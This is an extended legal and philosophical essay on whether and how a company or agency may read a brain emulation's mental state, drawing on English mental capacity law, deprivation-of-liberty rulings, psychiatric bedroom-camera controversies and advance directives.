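Emulations would also need a rule about restarts. If a copy refused to talk, the police could delete it, load the same file again and have a friendlier detective question the new copy, which wouldn't know that anyone had already asked. In a Canadian hypnosis case that Balakrishnan discusses, Justice Beetz observed that a suspect in an ordinary interview can refuse each question as it comes. A copy can too, but its refusal lasts only until somebody restarts the file. One refusal would therefore have to count for every later run. Deleting a copy that had refused might also be a much graver wrong than questioning it.

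Ana might want the interview if she is innocent and the copy can say so. Her consent wouldn't be enough, because the copy would be a separate person who could refuse. A court following Karol would want to know that both had agreed freely. It would also want to know how many copies her lawyer had already questioned in private, since he could run the file a hundred times and present only the most convincing interview.

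## Monitoring in a person's best interests under mental capacity law

Unlike the police, who would read Ana to solve a crime, the welfare agency wants to read her for her own good, and a right to silence does little to stop that. Hospitals and care homes already face a similar problem, because some people in their care can't consent to monitoring and may come to harm without it. In England and Wales, the main law on deciding for such people is the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Capacity is the legal ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, and best interests is the standard by which others decide for someone who lacks it. Suppose Ana's servers are in England and English law accepts her as a person.

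### How the Act works

Everyone must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide until they have tried all practicable ways of helping her decide, and an unwise decision doesn't by itself show that she lacks capacity.

Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person is unable to make a decision if she can't understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her choice. Retaining it for a short time may be enough. The cause must be an impairment or disturbance of "the mind or brain", and it can be temporary. "Mind or brain" fits Ana better than "brain activity" did in Chile, since she needs only a mind. But here the phrase is part of a test that lets other people override her decisions, so she might prefer it not to fit.

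The test for capacity applies to one decision at a time. Ana might be unable to understand a contract for moving to another host but still know whether she wants a stranger to read her thoughts.

If she can't decide, whoever decides for her must work through an unranked checklist. They must consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, and when. They must involve her as far as they reasonably can, and take account of her past and present wishes, her beliefs and values, and especially anything relevant she wrote down while she had capacity. Where practicable, they must consult her carers, anyone she has named, and anyone with legal authority to act for her. Before acting, they must also consider whether something less restrictive would work as well.

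Usually no judge is involved. A carer who takes reasonable steps to check a person's capacity, and reasonably believes that the person lacks it and that the care is in their best interests, has the same legal protection as if the person had consented. If the carer uses restraint, they must also reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and it must be proportionate to that harm. But the Act defines restraint as using or threatening force against resistance, or restricting someone's movement. Reading Ana's state involves no force and doesn't restrict her movement, so the company could read it without meeting these extra conditions. A version of the Act for emulations would need to treat reading an emulation's state as at least as serious as holding someone's arm.

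### Supervision and liberty

The Act has stricter rules for arrangements that deprive someone of liberty, a term it takes from Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court decided when apparently ordinary care does this. Solicitors Journal's *AGNI and the end of the acid test* (2026) explains the majority's answer, which lawyers called the acid test. Under this test, someone who couldn't consent to her care was deprived of liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and wasn't free to leave. It didn't matter whether she was content, how homely the place was or why the staff were watching her.

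The test gave many more people an independent assessment, a representative and a way to challenge their care, but it overwhelmed the system. Applications in England rose from 13,715 to 137,540 in one year, and by 2022–23 councils were receiving about 300,000 a year.

Ana would have easily met the acid test, because the company logs her every second, controls everything she runs on and can refuse to transfer her. But on 2 June 2026, the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West* in a case about Northern Ireland's code of practice. The court's official summary, *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), lists six errors in the earlier ruling. Courts must now weigh the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and how staff impose them. In difficult cases, they can use a prison cell as a comparison. The purpose of the restrictions and the normality of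 the setting are relevant again.

Someone who lacks capacity under the Act can still give "valid consent" to confinement if she understands her living arrangements well enough to know and show whether she is happy with them. If there is serious doubt about what she feels, nobody should infer consent.

Much has changed since the early case described in Solicitors Journal's *Re AR*. Carers continuously supervised a 25-year-old man with severe learning disabilities and autism, limited his access to the community and physically redirected him when necessary. The judge wasn't satisfied that he understood the arrangements well enough to consent to them, but still found no deprivation of liberty because the restrictions were protective and fairly normal for someone with his needs.

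Under the new ruling, the company could describe its logging as care or point out that Ana seems content. It could also argue that she stays on its servers because she is software, since the court held that people whose own condition makes them unable to leave aren't deprived of their liberty. Ana's best answer is that she could leave if the company transferred her, so its refusal is like a locked door. The company might reply that a transfer is more like providing a wheelchair. *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) reports that the court treated any duty to provide one as a separate question. A court could accept either argument, particularly as Article 5 concerns physical liberty and Ana has no body.

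Three charities that intervened in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. Their concern is understandable, because people who no longer meet the definition of deprivation of liberty lose the regular reviews that came with it, though the judges may be right that wanting those reviews is no reason to stretch the meaning of "liberty". Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* reproduces a passage in which the court also acknowledged that carers can misuse electronic monitoring.

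Even under the new ruling, Ana's contentment wouldn't authorise the company to read her with a decoder. The Care Quality Commission, England's care regulator, explains in its *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* that "valid consent" to confinement doesn't count as consent to care or treatment. For example, someone who seems happy in a care home hasn't thereby agreed to an injection.

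### George's letters

Ana can claim privacy without showing that she has lost her liberty, because Article 8 of the Convention protects private life separately. The English case closest to her situation, *J Council v GU* (2012), is mainly about Article 8.

Mr Justice Mostyn called the man at the centre of the case George. He was 57, had several mental disorders, including paedophilia, and lived in a private care home. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *J Council v GU & Ors* (2012), he compulsively wrote letters about his sexual fantasies and had left some in public places. Everyone in the case, including the lawyer representing him, agreed that he couldn't make decisions about his care and that it was in his best interests to stay in the home under restrictions. Staff occasionally strip-searched him, monitored his letters and listened to his side of telephone calls.

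Article 8 allows interference with private life only "in accordance with the law". Mental Health Law Online's *J Council v GU* (2012) explains that the person affected must be able to find the rules and foresee their consequences, and that the rules must clearly limit any discretion they give to officials. Detailed legislation governed searches and telephone monitoring in high-security psychiatric hospitals, but the judge, Mostyn J, found nothing equivalent for people in private care homes.

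The parties therefore agreed on a 52-page policy on searches and monitoring. The NHS trust would review each part of it periodically and receive monthly reports, and the Care Quality Commission would follow George's case in its inspections. The court would also review the arrangements every year to the extent that they deprived him of his liberty, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Court of Protection approves arrangements for safeguarding Article 8 rights* (2013). Mostyn disagreed with the care home's argument that the policies weren't legally necessary. He thought a court order might be enough for a one-off matter such as an operation, but that long-term, invasive monitoring would probably need detailed policies and public oversight.

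A log of Ana's whole mind is far more invasive than listening to one side of a phone call, so a line in the company's terms of service shouldn't be enough to authorise it. The precedent has limits, though. The parties had already agreed the order, so Mostyn didn't have to decide exactly what Article 8 requires. George's monitoring protected other people as well as him, while the agency wants to inspect Ana purely for her own sake. But 39 Essex Chambers point out that the ruling's logic also covers people who haven't been deprived of their liberty, which matters more now that the Supreme Court has narrowed what counts as deprivation.

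### A camera in the bedroom

George's carers had to open his letters themselves, whereas a system called Oxevision monitors mental health patients automatically. About half of England's NHS mental health trusts have used it, though Channel 4 News' *The mental health patients being monitored by controversial camera system* puts the figure at 40 percent. An infrared camera in the bedroom measures pulse and breathing rate, and software alerts staff to movement that may need attention. The main aim is to keep patients safe without waking them all night for checks. The Care Quality Commission's *Brief guide* (2025) lists fewer falls, assaults and incidents of self-harm among the hoped-for benefits.

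Staff see video clips of up to 15 seconds, but the system may store much more. Oppenheim reported in *NHS trusts 'must stop' filming mental health patients in bedrooms 24/7* that it recorded continuously and kept the video for 24 to 72 hours. The company running Ana's distress monitor would likewise hold far more than the agency saw.

The evidence of benefit is thin. LBC's *Use of controversial cameras to monitor mental health patients to be examined* reports LIO Health's claim that its system helped staff respond to 1,774 incidents in which patients could otherwise have come to serious harm. That count doesn't show how many of those patients staff would have reached anyway. A systematic review commissioned by the NHS found that current evidence didn't support using surveillance technology on mental health wards to improve safety, improve care or cut costs. The company's head of patient safety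 has objected that this doesn't prove the system ineffective or unsafe. She's right, but a hospital should have better evidence of benefit before it films patients in their bedrooms.

Evidence of harm comes mostly from individual cases. Channel 4 News' *Why cameras in mental health bedrooms are under scrutiny* describes a mental health worker it calls Loretta, who had questioned how her employer used Oxevision and became a patient herself a year later. She says she refused consent but staff used the system anyway, and that she moved her mattress into the shower room to get away from the camera, where the shower came on every couple of hours and soaked her.

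As part of her illness, Sophie Alderman, 27, feared that people were spying on her. Staff at an Essex hospital monitored her with an Oxevision camera, and she killed herself in August 2022. Her mother told a public inquiry that the camera had contributed to her daughter's paranoia and that she had found no clear record of consent. Another Essex patient, Elise Sebastian, died in 2021, aged 16, after staff had silenced her Oxevision alarm.

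According to UA.News' *Families call for ban on cameras in England's psychiatric wards*, which relays a Guardian report, the inquiry heard that five patients at the Essex trust died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years while the system was monitoring them. The wards treat patients who are already at high risk, so the deaths are not evidence that cameras kill people. They show that monitoring protects patients only if someone responds to it. If an agency collected Ana's distress score and did nothing when it reached 9 out of 10, it would have invaded her privacy for no benefit.

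The dispute over consent is partly about who has to obtain it. LIO Health says it supports explicit consent but doesn't tell hospitals how to use its product. In January 2025, the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Use of digital monitoring technology in mental health settings* opposed blanket use and called for independent research. The next month, NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* told hospitals to seek consent from every patient who has capacity. If a patient lacks capacity, staff should ask someone with legal authority to consent for her or, if there is no such person, follow the best-interests process. They should ask her again if she regains capacity. The Care Quality Commission's guide, published that August, also rules out covert surveillance and using the cameras to reduce staff numbers.

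None of this is a ban. NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, called the NHS principles a "weak appeal" that doesn't oblige hospitals to follow them. In a February 2025 update to *Our position on Oxevision, the new monitoring system in mental health units* (2023), Rethink Mental Illness said hospitals should pause the system until they could show they were following the principles. The inquiry's chair, Baroness Lampard, is considering whether to make interim recommendations about Oxevision.

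### Best interests or will and preferences?

Some critics reject the best-interests standard altogether, so better guidance wouldn't satisfy them. They rely on the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the UK ratified in 2009 but Parliament hasn't incorporated into domestic law. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires safeguards to respect a person's "rights, will and preferences". In 2014, the UN committee that monitors the convention called on governments to replace decisions made in people's best interests with support for their own decisions. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee says others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences.

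Article 22 forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with disabled people's privacy, wherever they live, and protects their health information on an equal basis with others. The two articles suggest that Ana shouldn't lose her say over who reads her just because a fault has confused her. But under the English checklist, an official could note her refusal, weigh it against other considerations and read her anyway.

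Defenders of the Act answer that wishes already count for a great deal. In *Aintree v James* (2013), the Supreme Court held that best interests should be considered from the patient's point of view. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), a judge refused to authorise amputating a man's infected foot because he fiercely opposed it, although he lacked capacity and would probably die without the operation.

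Defenders also point out that a person's will and preferences can conflict. Someone may beg for treatment and then, in a delirium, pull out the drip. Anyone applying the "best interpretation" standard still has to judge which of these expresses what the patient really wants. And if an emulation's present wishes always prevailed, a fault that made her refuse all help could leave her in agony.

They are right that judgment is needed, but an unranked list makes it too easy to overrule someone, as the critics say. The Act would be better if it required anyone overriding her known wishes to give a specific reason.

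The convention's standard also poses a danger for Ana, because an agency told to follow her will might claim that it had to decode her thoughts to learn what she wanted. Article 22 is a good reason to reject that claim, since her wish for privacy could hardly count for much if the agency had to violate her privacy to discover it.

### Asking Ana

The best parts of the Act, the George case and the NHS guidance can be combined into a procedure for Ana:

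1. The agency states exactly what it wants. "Ana's distress score for the next seven days" is specific enough to decide about, while "monitoring" isn't.
2. Everyone assumes that she can decide. Someone explains what the agency would see, what it could infer and who else would have access.
3. If there is real doubt about her capacity, an assessor independent of the company talks to her. The assessor doesn't read her state.
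4. If she can decide, the agency follows her answer.
5. If she can't, the agency considers whether the decision can wait. If it can't, a decision-maker independent of the company asks what she wants now, looks at what she wanted before, and consults people she trusts and anyone with legal authority to act for her.
6. They choose the least revealing reading that will do the job, set an end date and report it to an outside supervisor.
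7. When she recovers, they tell her what they read and ask for her consent before reading any more.

**Ana refuses while she is competent.** Her sister has stopped speaking to her, and a friend tells the agency that Ana no longer answers messages. The agency asks Ana for a week of distress scores. She repeats the request accurately and says that she is grieving and would rather be miserable in private. The assessor may think this unwise, but Ana has understood and weighed the information, so the agency must accept her refusal. It can give her a number to call, or ask again if something changes, but it can't keep asking until she gives in.

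Her refusal could lead to serious harm. If her distress is at 9 and rising, nobody will know unless she tells them. The Act allows a similar risk for biological people, who may refuse treatment even if they die as a result.

A company that mistreated its emulations might also pressure them to refuse inspection. English courts can protect adults with capacity who are being coerced, but someone would first have to speak to Ana privately. On the company's servers, a private conversation would require a technical lock that stopped the company from reading it, and someone independent would need to check that the lock worked.

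A storage error damages part of Ana's emulated brain and leaves her confused. She thinks it is the morning of her scan, keeps asking for her sister and forgets each explanation before it is finished. She also says no to every question, including whether she is in pain. Engineers expect the repair to take two days.

The assessor finds that Ana can't retain the information even briefly, clearly because of a disturbance in the functioning of her mind. The decision can't wait two days when she may be terrified. She has appointed no attorney, but her sister reports that Ana hated the logs and once said she wouldn't mind an alarm that went off if she were in agony. Such a remark is evidence of her wishes. The next section considers when an advance instruction should bind others.

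Somebody should sit and talk with her first, because this may be enough to calm her and show how she feels. If it isn't, the agency could receive a distress alarm for two days. The engineers may need the raw state around the damage to repair it, but they don't need to decode the quarrel. Her repeated "no" still counts as a present wish. If she seems frightened of the alarm, or her sister objects to it, the agency should take the dispute to court.

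The company might suggest pausing her until the repair is finished, like keeping a patient under anaesthetic, so that nobody has to read anything except the damaged part. This is quite attractive for her privacy, but it stops her whole life for two days, and she may not want that. Restoring yesterday's copy would be worse, since it would erase whatever she has experienced since then. The least revealing option isn't always the least restrictive, so the decision-maker has to compare what she would lose under each.

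### When the assessor can see too much

The procedure bars the assessor from inspecting Ana's state because of the requirement to "use or weigh" information. An assessor normally judges this from the reasons a person gives, but a decoder could also reveal reasons Ana kept to herself. Perhaps she refused partly because the official sounded like her old headmistress, and partly to spite her sister. Most people's decisions probably have similarly mixed motives, but only an emulation's assessor can see them. The Act protects unwise choices, yet an assessor with that much material could nearly always call such a choice disordered.

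Objecting to monitoring is especially easy to treat as a symptom. If the decoder detects that Ana is afraid of being watched, an official may call her paranoid and decide that she can't refuse, even though someone is watching her. A fear can be accurate even when it is a symptom. Sophie Alderman's fear of spying was part of an illness, and she did have a camera in her bedroom.

One argument for letting assessors read Ana's state is that a fault might garble her speech while leaving her thinking clear, and a reading could show that she understood everything. She should be able to ask for a reading to prove that she has capacity. But nobody should infer anything from her failure to ask, because all emulations would then soon have to allow readings to keep their right to mental privacy.

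Teo would fare worse than Ana under the checklist because it relies on what someone wanted before losing capacity, and growing up watched may have shaped everything he ever wanted. The Act's powers also mostly don't apply to anyone under 16, so for much of his childhood the adults responsible for him would decide, and they might well work for his host.

### When the carer is also the owner

The Act protects carers who act on a reasonable belief about someone's best interests. This works tolerably well for a nurse who has nothing to gain by misjudging them. But Ana's company might use her logs to train its products, and it would save money by keeping her quiet. If the company could decide that she lacked capacity, it could also decide that inspecting her was in her best interests.

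The company could even create the facts it relied on, since a badly timed pause could leave Ana confused and an edit could leave her content. *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), the government's guidance for care staff, warns that compliance doesn't automatically mean consent. It tells staff to watch for sedating drugs, fear of consequences and perceived pressure, all of which can hide what someone wants. Ana has reason to fear a company that can pause her, and an edit to her mood could hide her wishes more effectively than any sedative. If the company made her content in this way, her contentment shouldn't count as agreement.

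Oxevision's maker could say that hospitals were responsible for consent, and a lawyer for some of the families told the inquiry that no regulator had accepted responsibility for the system's use. Ana's company would be the maker, the hospital and the landlord at once. It would be clear whom to blame, but no outsider would ordinarily see what the company was doing. George at least had an NHS trust and a regulator checking on his care home.

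The company therefore shouldn't assess Ana's capacity, decide what is in her best interests or approve its own request to read her. It would still run the servers, so it could ignore a refusal or keep reading after the end date. An outside auditor could check the access records without seeing the contents of her mind, but only if the company couldn't alter those records.

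## Consent given in advance: directives and Ulysses contracts

When a storage error left Ana confused, the best guide to her wishes was a remark her sister happened to remember. Ana could have left clearer instructions while she was well, as some people do in case they develop dementia or have another bipolar episode. How binding such instructions are depends on whether she refuses something, asks for it, appoints someone to decide, or tells others to ignore her later objections.

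### Four kinds of instruction

| Instruction | What Ana might write | Force in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Advance refusal | "If I can't decide, nobody may decode my thoughts" | Binding, but only for medical treatment |
| Advance request | "If I can't decide, switch on a distress alarm" | Not binding, though others must take it into account |
| Proxy appointment | "My sister decides for me" | Her sister gets legal authority, but must act in Ana's best interests |
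| Ulysses contract | "Switch on the alarm even if I object at the time" | No specific law |

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lets an adult who has capacity make an "advance decision" to refuse a specified treatment. Once she can no longer consent to that treatment, the decision has the same effect as a refusal made at that moment with capacity. She can express it in everyday language, but a refusal of life-sustaining treatment needs a signature, a witness and a statement that it applies even if her life is at risk. The refusal lapses if she withdraws it while she has capacity or does something clearly inconsistent with it. It also doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to think that something she didn't anticipate would have changed her mind.

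An advance decision covers only treatment by a health care provider. If a court decided that reading Ana's state was observation rather than treatment, her advance refusal of decoding would be just one of the wishes considered under the best-interests checklist.

A proxy can respond to events that nobody foresaw. Age UK's *Advance decisions, advance statements and living wills* (2024) explains that an appointed attorney must decide in the person's best interests. Ana's sister would be an awkward choice while the two are quarrelling, because she might want to find out what Ana thinks of her. People may also prefer to give the instructions themselves. *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 76 percent of participants with severe mental illness, including all those with bipolar disorder, chose to write instructions rather than name a proxy.

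A Ulysses contract is named after Homer's hero, who wanted to hear the Sirens sing and survive. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. The psychiatric equivalent is a self-binding directive, in which someone consents in advance to compulsory care during a future crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, points out that people can't revoke such a directive in the circumstances they wrote it for.

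The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding since 2008. Before then, Dutch patients could carry a crisis card listing what they had agreed with their carers. But according to the law's explanatory memorandum, patients could abandon those agreements at any moment, so the card gave nobody a legal ground for overriding their resistance.

Under the current Dutch rules, published on Officiële bekendmakingen, anyone aged 16 or over who can reasonably assess their own interests may draw up a directive with the clinician responsible for their care. It must state what would trigger compulsory care, what that care would be, how long it could last, what would end it and when the directive expires. An independent doctor or another approved expert must certify that the person can make the decision. When the trigger occurs, a public prosecutor must ask a court to authorise the care.

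*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) reports that this can take more than four weeks, which is much too slow for a manic episode. Few people complete self-binding directives, and clinicians rarely provide compulsory care under one.

### What people with bipolar disorder want

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed an online survey that a British charity had emailed to 20,134 people in 2017. Of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 719 (77 percent) thought it was a good idea for someone's care plan to apply even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode. Among the 565 who clearly explained their view, 463 (82 percent) were in favour, 37 were ambivalent and 65 were against.

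Nearly nine in ten supporters gave the same reason, that illness distorts their thinking. One, who had already agreed to be detained by staff if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." About half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, such as a plan going out of date. Twenty-six thought that what they wanted in a crisis was still valid, and the same number feared for their rights or self-respect. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human."

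The figures probably overstate support. Fewer than 6 percent of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, and the question opened with the statement that some people thought self-binding was a good idea. Support was also lower when people were asked about themselves. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham et al., 2023), a separate Dutch interview study, cites the same survey as finding that 69 percent wanted such a clause in their own directive. Still, the results are awkward for the UN disability committee, which wants to abolish involuntary treatment, because many of the people it hopes to protect want to be able to authorise it.

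The survey's findings are less helpful to Ana's company. Most of the people who gave reasons had been in hospital for their mental health, and a third had been detained there. They were planning for a state they had experienced, whereas Ana's original had never been an emulation. *Why have I not been told about this?*, the first report on the survey, also found that people who trusted mental health services were more interested in self-binding. Ana's company profits from her logs, so she has less reason to trust it than Ulysses had to trust his crew, who wanted to get him home.

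### Should the earlier self decide?

A bipolar episode usually ends, and the patient can then say whether she is glad that others followed her plan. Severe dementia, where no such check is possible, is the main example in a long dispute between the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the law professor Rebecca Dresser about whether earlier instructions should govern someone who has changed.

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, asks why we respect people's choices. If it is because people usually know what is good for them, advance instructions deserve little weight, since people are not experts on circumstances they have never been in. But we also let people make choices they think are bad for them, such as smoking. Dworkin concludes that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own values. Someone who cares about the shape of her whole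 life will care how it ends, so her control has to extend to the time after she loses capacity, which Dworkin calls "precedent autonomy".

Dworkin's test case is a Jehovah's Witness who signs a refusal of blood transfusions and asks doctors to hold him to it even if he weakens. If he later pleads for blood while competent, Dworkin thinks they should give it to him, because he has changed his mind. If an accident has left him deranged, they should withhold it, because he can no longer revoke his decision. Dworkin accepts the harsh consequence that, by the same reasoning, respecting the autonomy of a man with dementia could mean letting him die while he begs to live. Others might have good reasons to save him, but doing so would go against his autonomy.

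Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, replies that people tend to overestimate how miserable they would be with a disability, and that many adapt. A patient may also have forgotten the values behind her directive and now care about other things. Dresser would therefore limit the power of directives and reject options that would distress the patient as she is now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes Dresser's further argument that a decision made today can affect only the present and future, so there is no point in serving interests the patient no longer has.

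In his later work, Dworkin answered by distinguishing experiential interests, such as enjoying a song, from critical interests, such as a parent's interest in her child doing well. A critical interest can outlast the person's awareness of it. If a sailor cared about preserving his wooden boat, we can still do something for him by preserving it after he dies.

Dworkin is right that an interest can outlast our ability to think about it, but this doesn't show that it should override a strong present interest. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a useful middle position. She points out that someone can still have values when she is too confused to act on them, as when a woman with Alzheimer's disease can't plan a visit but still cares about her family. On Jaworska's view, those remaining values have authority, and others should help her act on them.

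Most directives about monitoring would cause less conflict than directives about death. If Ana asked for an alarm in case of agony and is now in agony, raising the alarm serves both her earlier values and her present interests. The two conflict if she refused all inspection and is now suffering where nobody can see it, or if she agreed to decoding and is now terrified of it.

### The Dutch dementia case

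In 2016, a Dutch nursing-home doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia who had left written instructions for that situation. Prosecutors charged the doctor with murder, arguing that she should have done more to establish that the patient wanted to die (DutchNews, *Supreme Court clears euthanasia doctor of murdering severe dementia patient*, 2020). It was the first prosecution of a doctor under the country's 2002 euthanasia law (Asscher and van de Vathorst, *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor*, 2020). A district court acquitted her, and the case went to the Supreme Court solely to clarify the law.

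The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) held that a doctor may follow a patient's written request for euthanasia after advanced dementia has left her unable to express her will. The request must specifically cover that situation, though doctors may interpret its wording using other evidence of what she intended. She must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and the doctor has reason to consult two independent doctors instead of one. Her words or behaviour can rule euthanasia out if they show that her condition isn't the one she described in the request.

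Supporters of Dworkin can point out that the court gave legal force to a written request whose author could no longer confirm it. But the patient must also be suffering unbearably, so a Dutch doctor couldn't end the life of someone who is contentedly listening to music, however clearly she had asked for it. The case is harder when a patient is suffering and also resists. The court treats her resistance as evidence of whether her request fits the situation, so a doctor can still decide that it does.

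A sensible rule for monitoring could have the same structure, requiring both a specific past instruction and a real present need. The evidence wouldn't have to be as strong as for euthanasia, because the stakes are usually lower and someone can switch off an alarm. But decoding Ana's thoughts can't be undone, so advance consent to it should face a stricter test than advance consent to a distress score.

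### Ana's signature

Suppose the company produces a form that Ana's original signed before the scan. It reads, "I consent to inspection of my emulation's state for as long as it runs." Ana is competent and refuses the inspection. Whether the consent was hers depends on whether she is the same person as her original.

If Ana is the same person as her original, she is like the Jehovah's Witness who pleads for blood while competent, and even Dworkin would let her change her mind. Under English law, an advance decision about treatment likewise doesn't apply while the person can still decide. Scholten and colleagues also consider it impermissible to use a self-binding directive to override a refusal by someone who has capacity.

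The company might answer that she made a contract and has benefited from running. That could entitle it to some money. A patient who backs out of an operation may owe the clinic a cancellation fee, but the surgeon still can't operate.

Perhaps Ana is instead a psychological continuer, someone who inherits her original's memories, values and plans but isn't strictly the same person. The company could then argue that she also inherited the consent. But her original could have withdrawn that consent at any time, so if Ana inherited it, she presumably inherited the power to withdraw it too.

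If she is a new person, her original consented for someone else. Parents do this for their children, but their authority exists for the child's benefit and ends as the child becomes able to decide. A similar form signed by Teo's parents before his scan would not have bound him at thirty. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock suggest that a person has something like a property right over a successor who is no longer a person, roughly as she has a say over her own corpse. They deny that this right extends to a successor who is a person, so their view doesn't help the company with Ana.

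All three views therefore give the same answer while Ana is competent, and a court could uphold her refusal without deciding who she is. The views give different answers once a fault leaves her unable to decide.

On the first view, her original's consent could count as an exercise of precedent autonomy. But Dworkin requires an actual decision made with the patient's present circumstances in mind, and signing a form about "inspection" in general hardly meets that requirement for a damaged emulation who thinks it is the morning of her scan. If she is a continuer, the form is evidence of values that she probably still held when she first woke up. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that our special concern for our own future should weaken as our psychological connections to it weaken, and the form might lose weight in the same way. Once Ana has lived for thirty years as an emulation, we can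 learn little about her from it. If she is a new person, the form records someone else's opinion, though that person knew her childhood extremely well.

These differences matter much less if Ana has written a directive of her own since start-up.

### What her original couldn't know

Consent usually requires some understanding of what one is agreeing to. Her original could read a description of the logging, but she had no experience of having a mind that others could open. She might have feared it too much, as people overestimate the misery of a disability, or too little, particularly if she was dying and would have signed anything. One of the Helsinki households that volunteered for cameras couldn't bear them for a full year, even though its members already knew what cameras were.

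Ana should therefore confirm any consent once she has lived as an emulation for a while. But faults may be most likely on her first morning, before anyone can ask her. Her original's consent can reasonably cover that period, much as a parent's does for a child, if it permits only a distress alarm and lapses as soon as Ana can answer.

If the company runs Ana at a hundred times normal speed, a consent that lasts one calendar year governs a century of her life, and the four weeks that a Dutch court procedure can take would last nearly eight years for her. An expiry date should follow her own time, so that she reconsiders after a year she has lived. The company should also slow her to normal speed whenever a biological assessor or judge has to decide something urgent. Otherwise, an official's one-hour drive to the office would mean about four more days of distress for her.

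Her consent should also end when there is a major change in what a reading can reveal. If the company pauses her for ten years, her consent will be only a moment old in her own time when she wakes, but engineers may have built a decoder that extracts her private thoughts from data that once yielded only a score.

### When copies disagree

A second Ana, started from the same backup, might accept monitoring that the first one refuses. Since each copy is a separate person, each answer should govern only the Ana who gave it. The copies shouldn't decide by vote, because the company could keep starting more until it had a majority. It could also keep restarting one file until somebody signed, so a refusal has to count for later runs from the same file, as with police questioning, and the auditor should have a record of every run.

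Copies also create an option that no dementia patient has. If a fault left Ana confused, the company could start yesterday's backup, explain what had happened and ask her what she would want. Unlike her original, this Ana would know the actual circumstances, so her answer would be better evidence than an old form. That would partly address Dresser's worry about bad predictions, though she still wouldn't know what the fault felt like.

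But she would be a new person with her own life ahead of her, and it would be monstrous to wake her for a ten-minute consultation and then delete her. If a second Ana is already running, asking her would be much better. She would still be answering for somebody else, so her view shouldn't override a clear directive that the confused Ana had written for herself.

### Consent as the price of running

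The company may have refused to run anybody who didn't sign. It could argue that Ana's original was a free adult who might have chosen another host or stayed alive. Even if that is true, Ana's alternative to signing again is to stop running. Scholten and colleagues report that patients and professionals worry about relatives and clinicians putting undue pressure on people who write directives. The company could put more pressure on Ana than relatives or clinicians can put on a patient, because it can switch her off.

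A host has to move Ana's state between machines and check the files for errors, and it can fairly refuse to run her without that access. But it can run her without decoding what she thinks of her sister, and her consent to such decoding should count only if the host would keep running her on the same terms after she refused.

The company has a better argument for insisting on a distress monitor. It might reasonably not want to risk running someone in agony without knowing. If every host insisted, though, Ana couldn't withhold her agreement, so it would add nothing to the case for monitoring. Legislators who think such monitoring is necessary should therefore require it openly and defend it as a welfare measure.

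### A directive that should bind

After the engineers repair her, Ana knows what a serious fault is like. She might now write:

1. If I don't answer anyone for a day of my own time, or I seem lost or terrified, slow me to normal speed and have an assessor who doesn't work for the company talk to me.
2. If the assessor finds that I can't decide, send the agency my distress score every hour, for at most two days of my time. Nobody may decode my thoughts.
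3. Do this even if I object, unless the monitoring itself seems to be what frightens me.
4. Stop as soon as I can decide again, and tell me what you saw.
5. This lasts for one year of my own time. It ends sooner if I cancel it while I can decide, or if the score starts to reveal more than it does now.

The first clause uses signs that other people can notice from outside. "If my distress goes above 8" would be more precise, but somebody would have to measure Ana's distress constantly to know when it passed 8. She could also agree to constant measurement, if she trusted a sealed program to do it and report nothing unless her distress passed 8.

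The third clause makes this a Ulysses contract, and its exception draws partly on both Dworkin and Dresser. If Ana is frightened because she thinks she is late for her scan, her "no" to the alarm is the sort of objection she told everyone to ignore. But if she is frightened because she knows someone is watching her, the alarm adds to the suffering she wanted it to relieve. An assessor may find it hard to tell which is happening, and should switch the alarm off if she calms down without it.

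English law is a better model than Dutch law for cancelling advance consent. In England, a person with capacity can withdraw an advance decision without writing anything down. Under the Dutch rules, withdrawing a directive requires the same procedure as making one, including the signatures of the responsible clinician and the institution's medical director. If the Dutch rule applied to Ana, she might need her host's signature before the host had to stop reading her.

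The Dutch experience also suggests that too many safeguards can leave a directive unused. Ana's directive would be useless if a two-day assessment had to come before a two-day alarm. The Mental Capacity Act partly solves this problem by letting staff do what they reasonably believe is necessary to prevent a serious deterioration while a court considers a disputed advance decision. The alarm could likewise start at once if the assessor couldn't reach Ana quickly, and the agency would delete the scores if it turned out that she had been able to decide all along.

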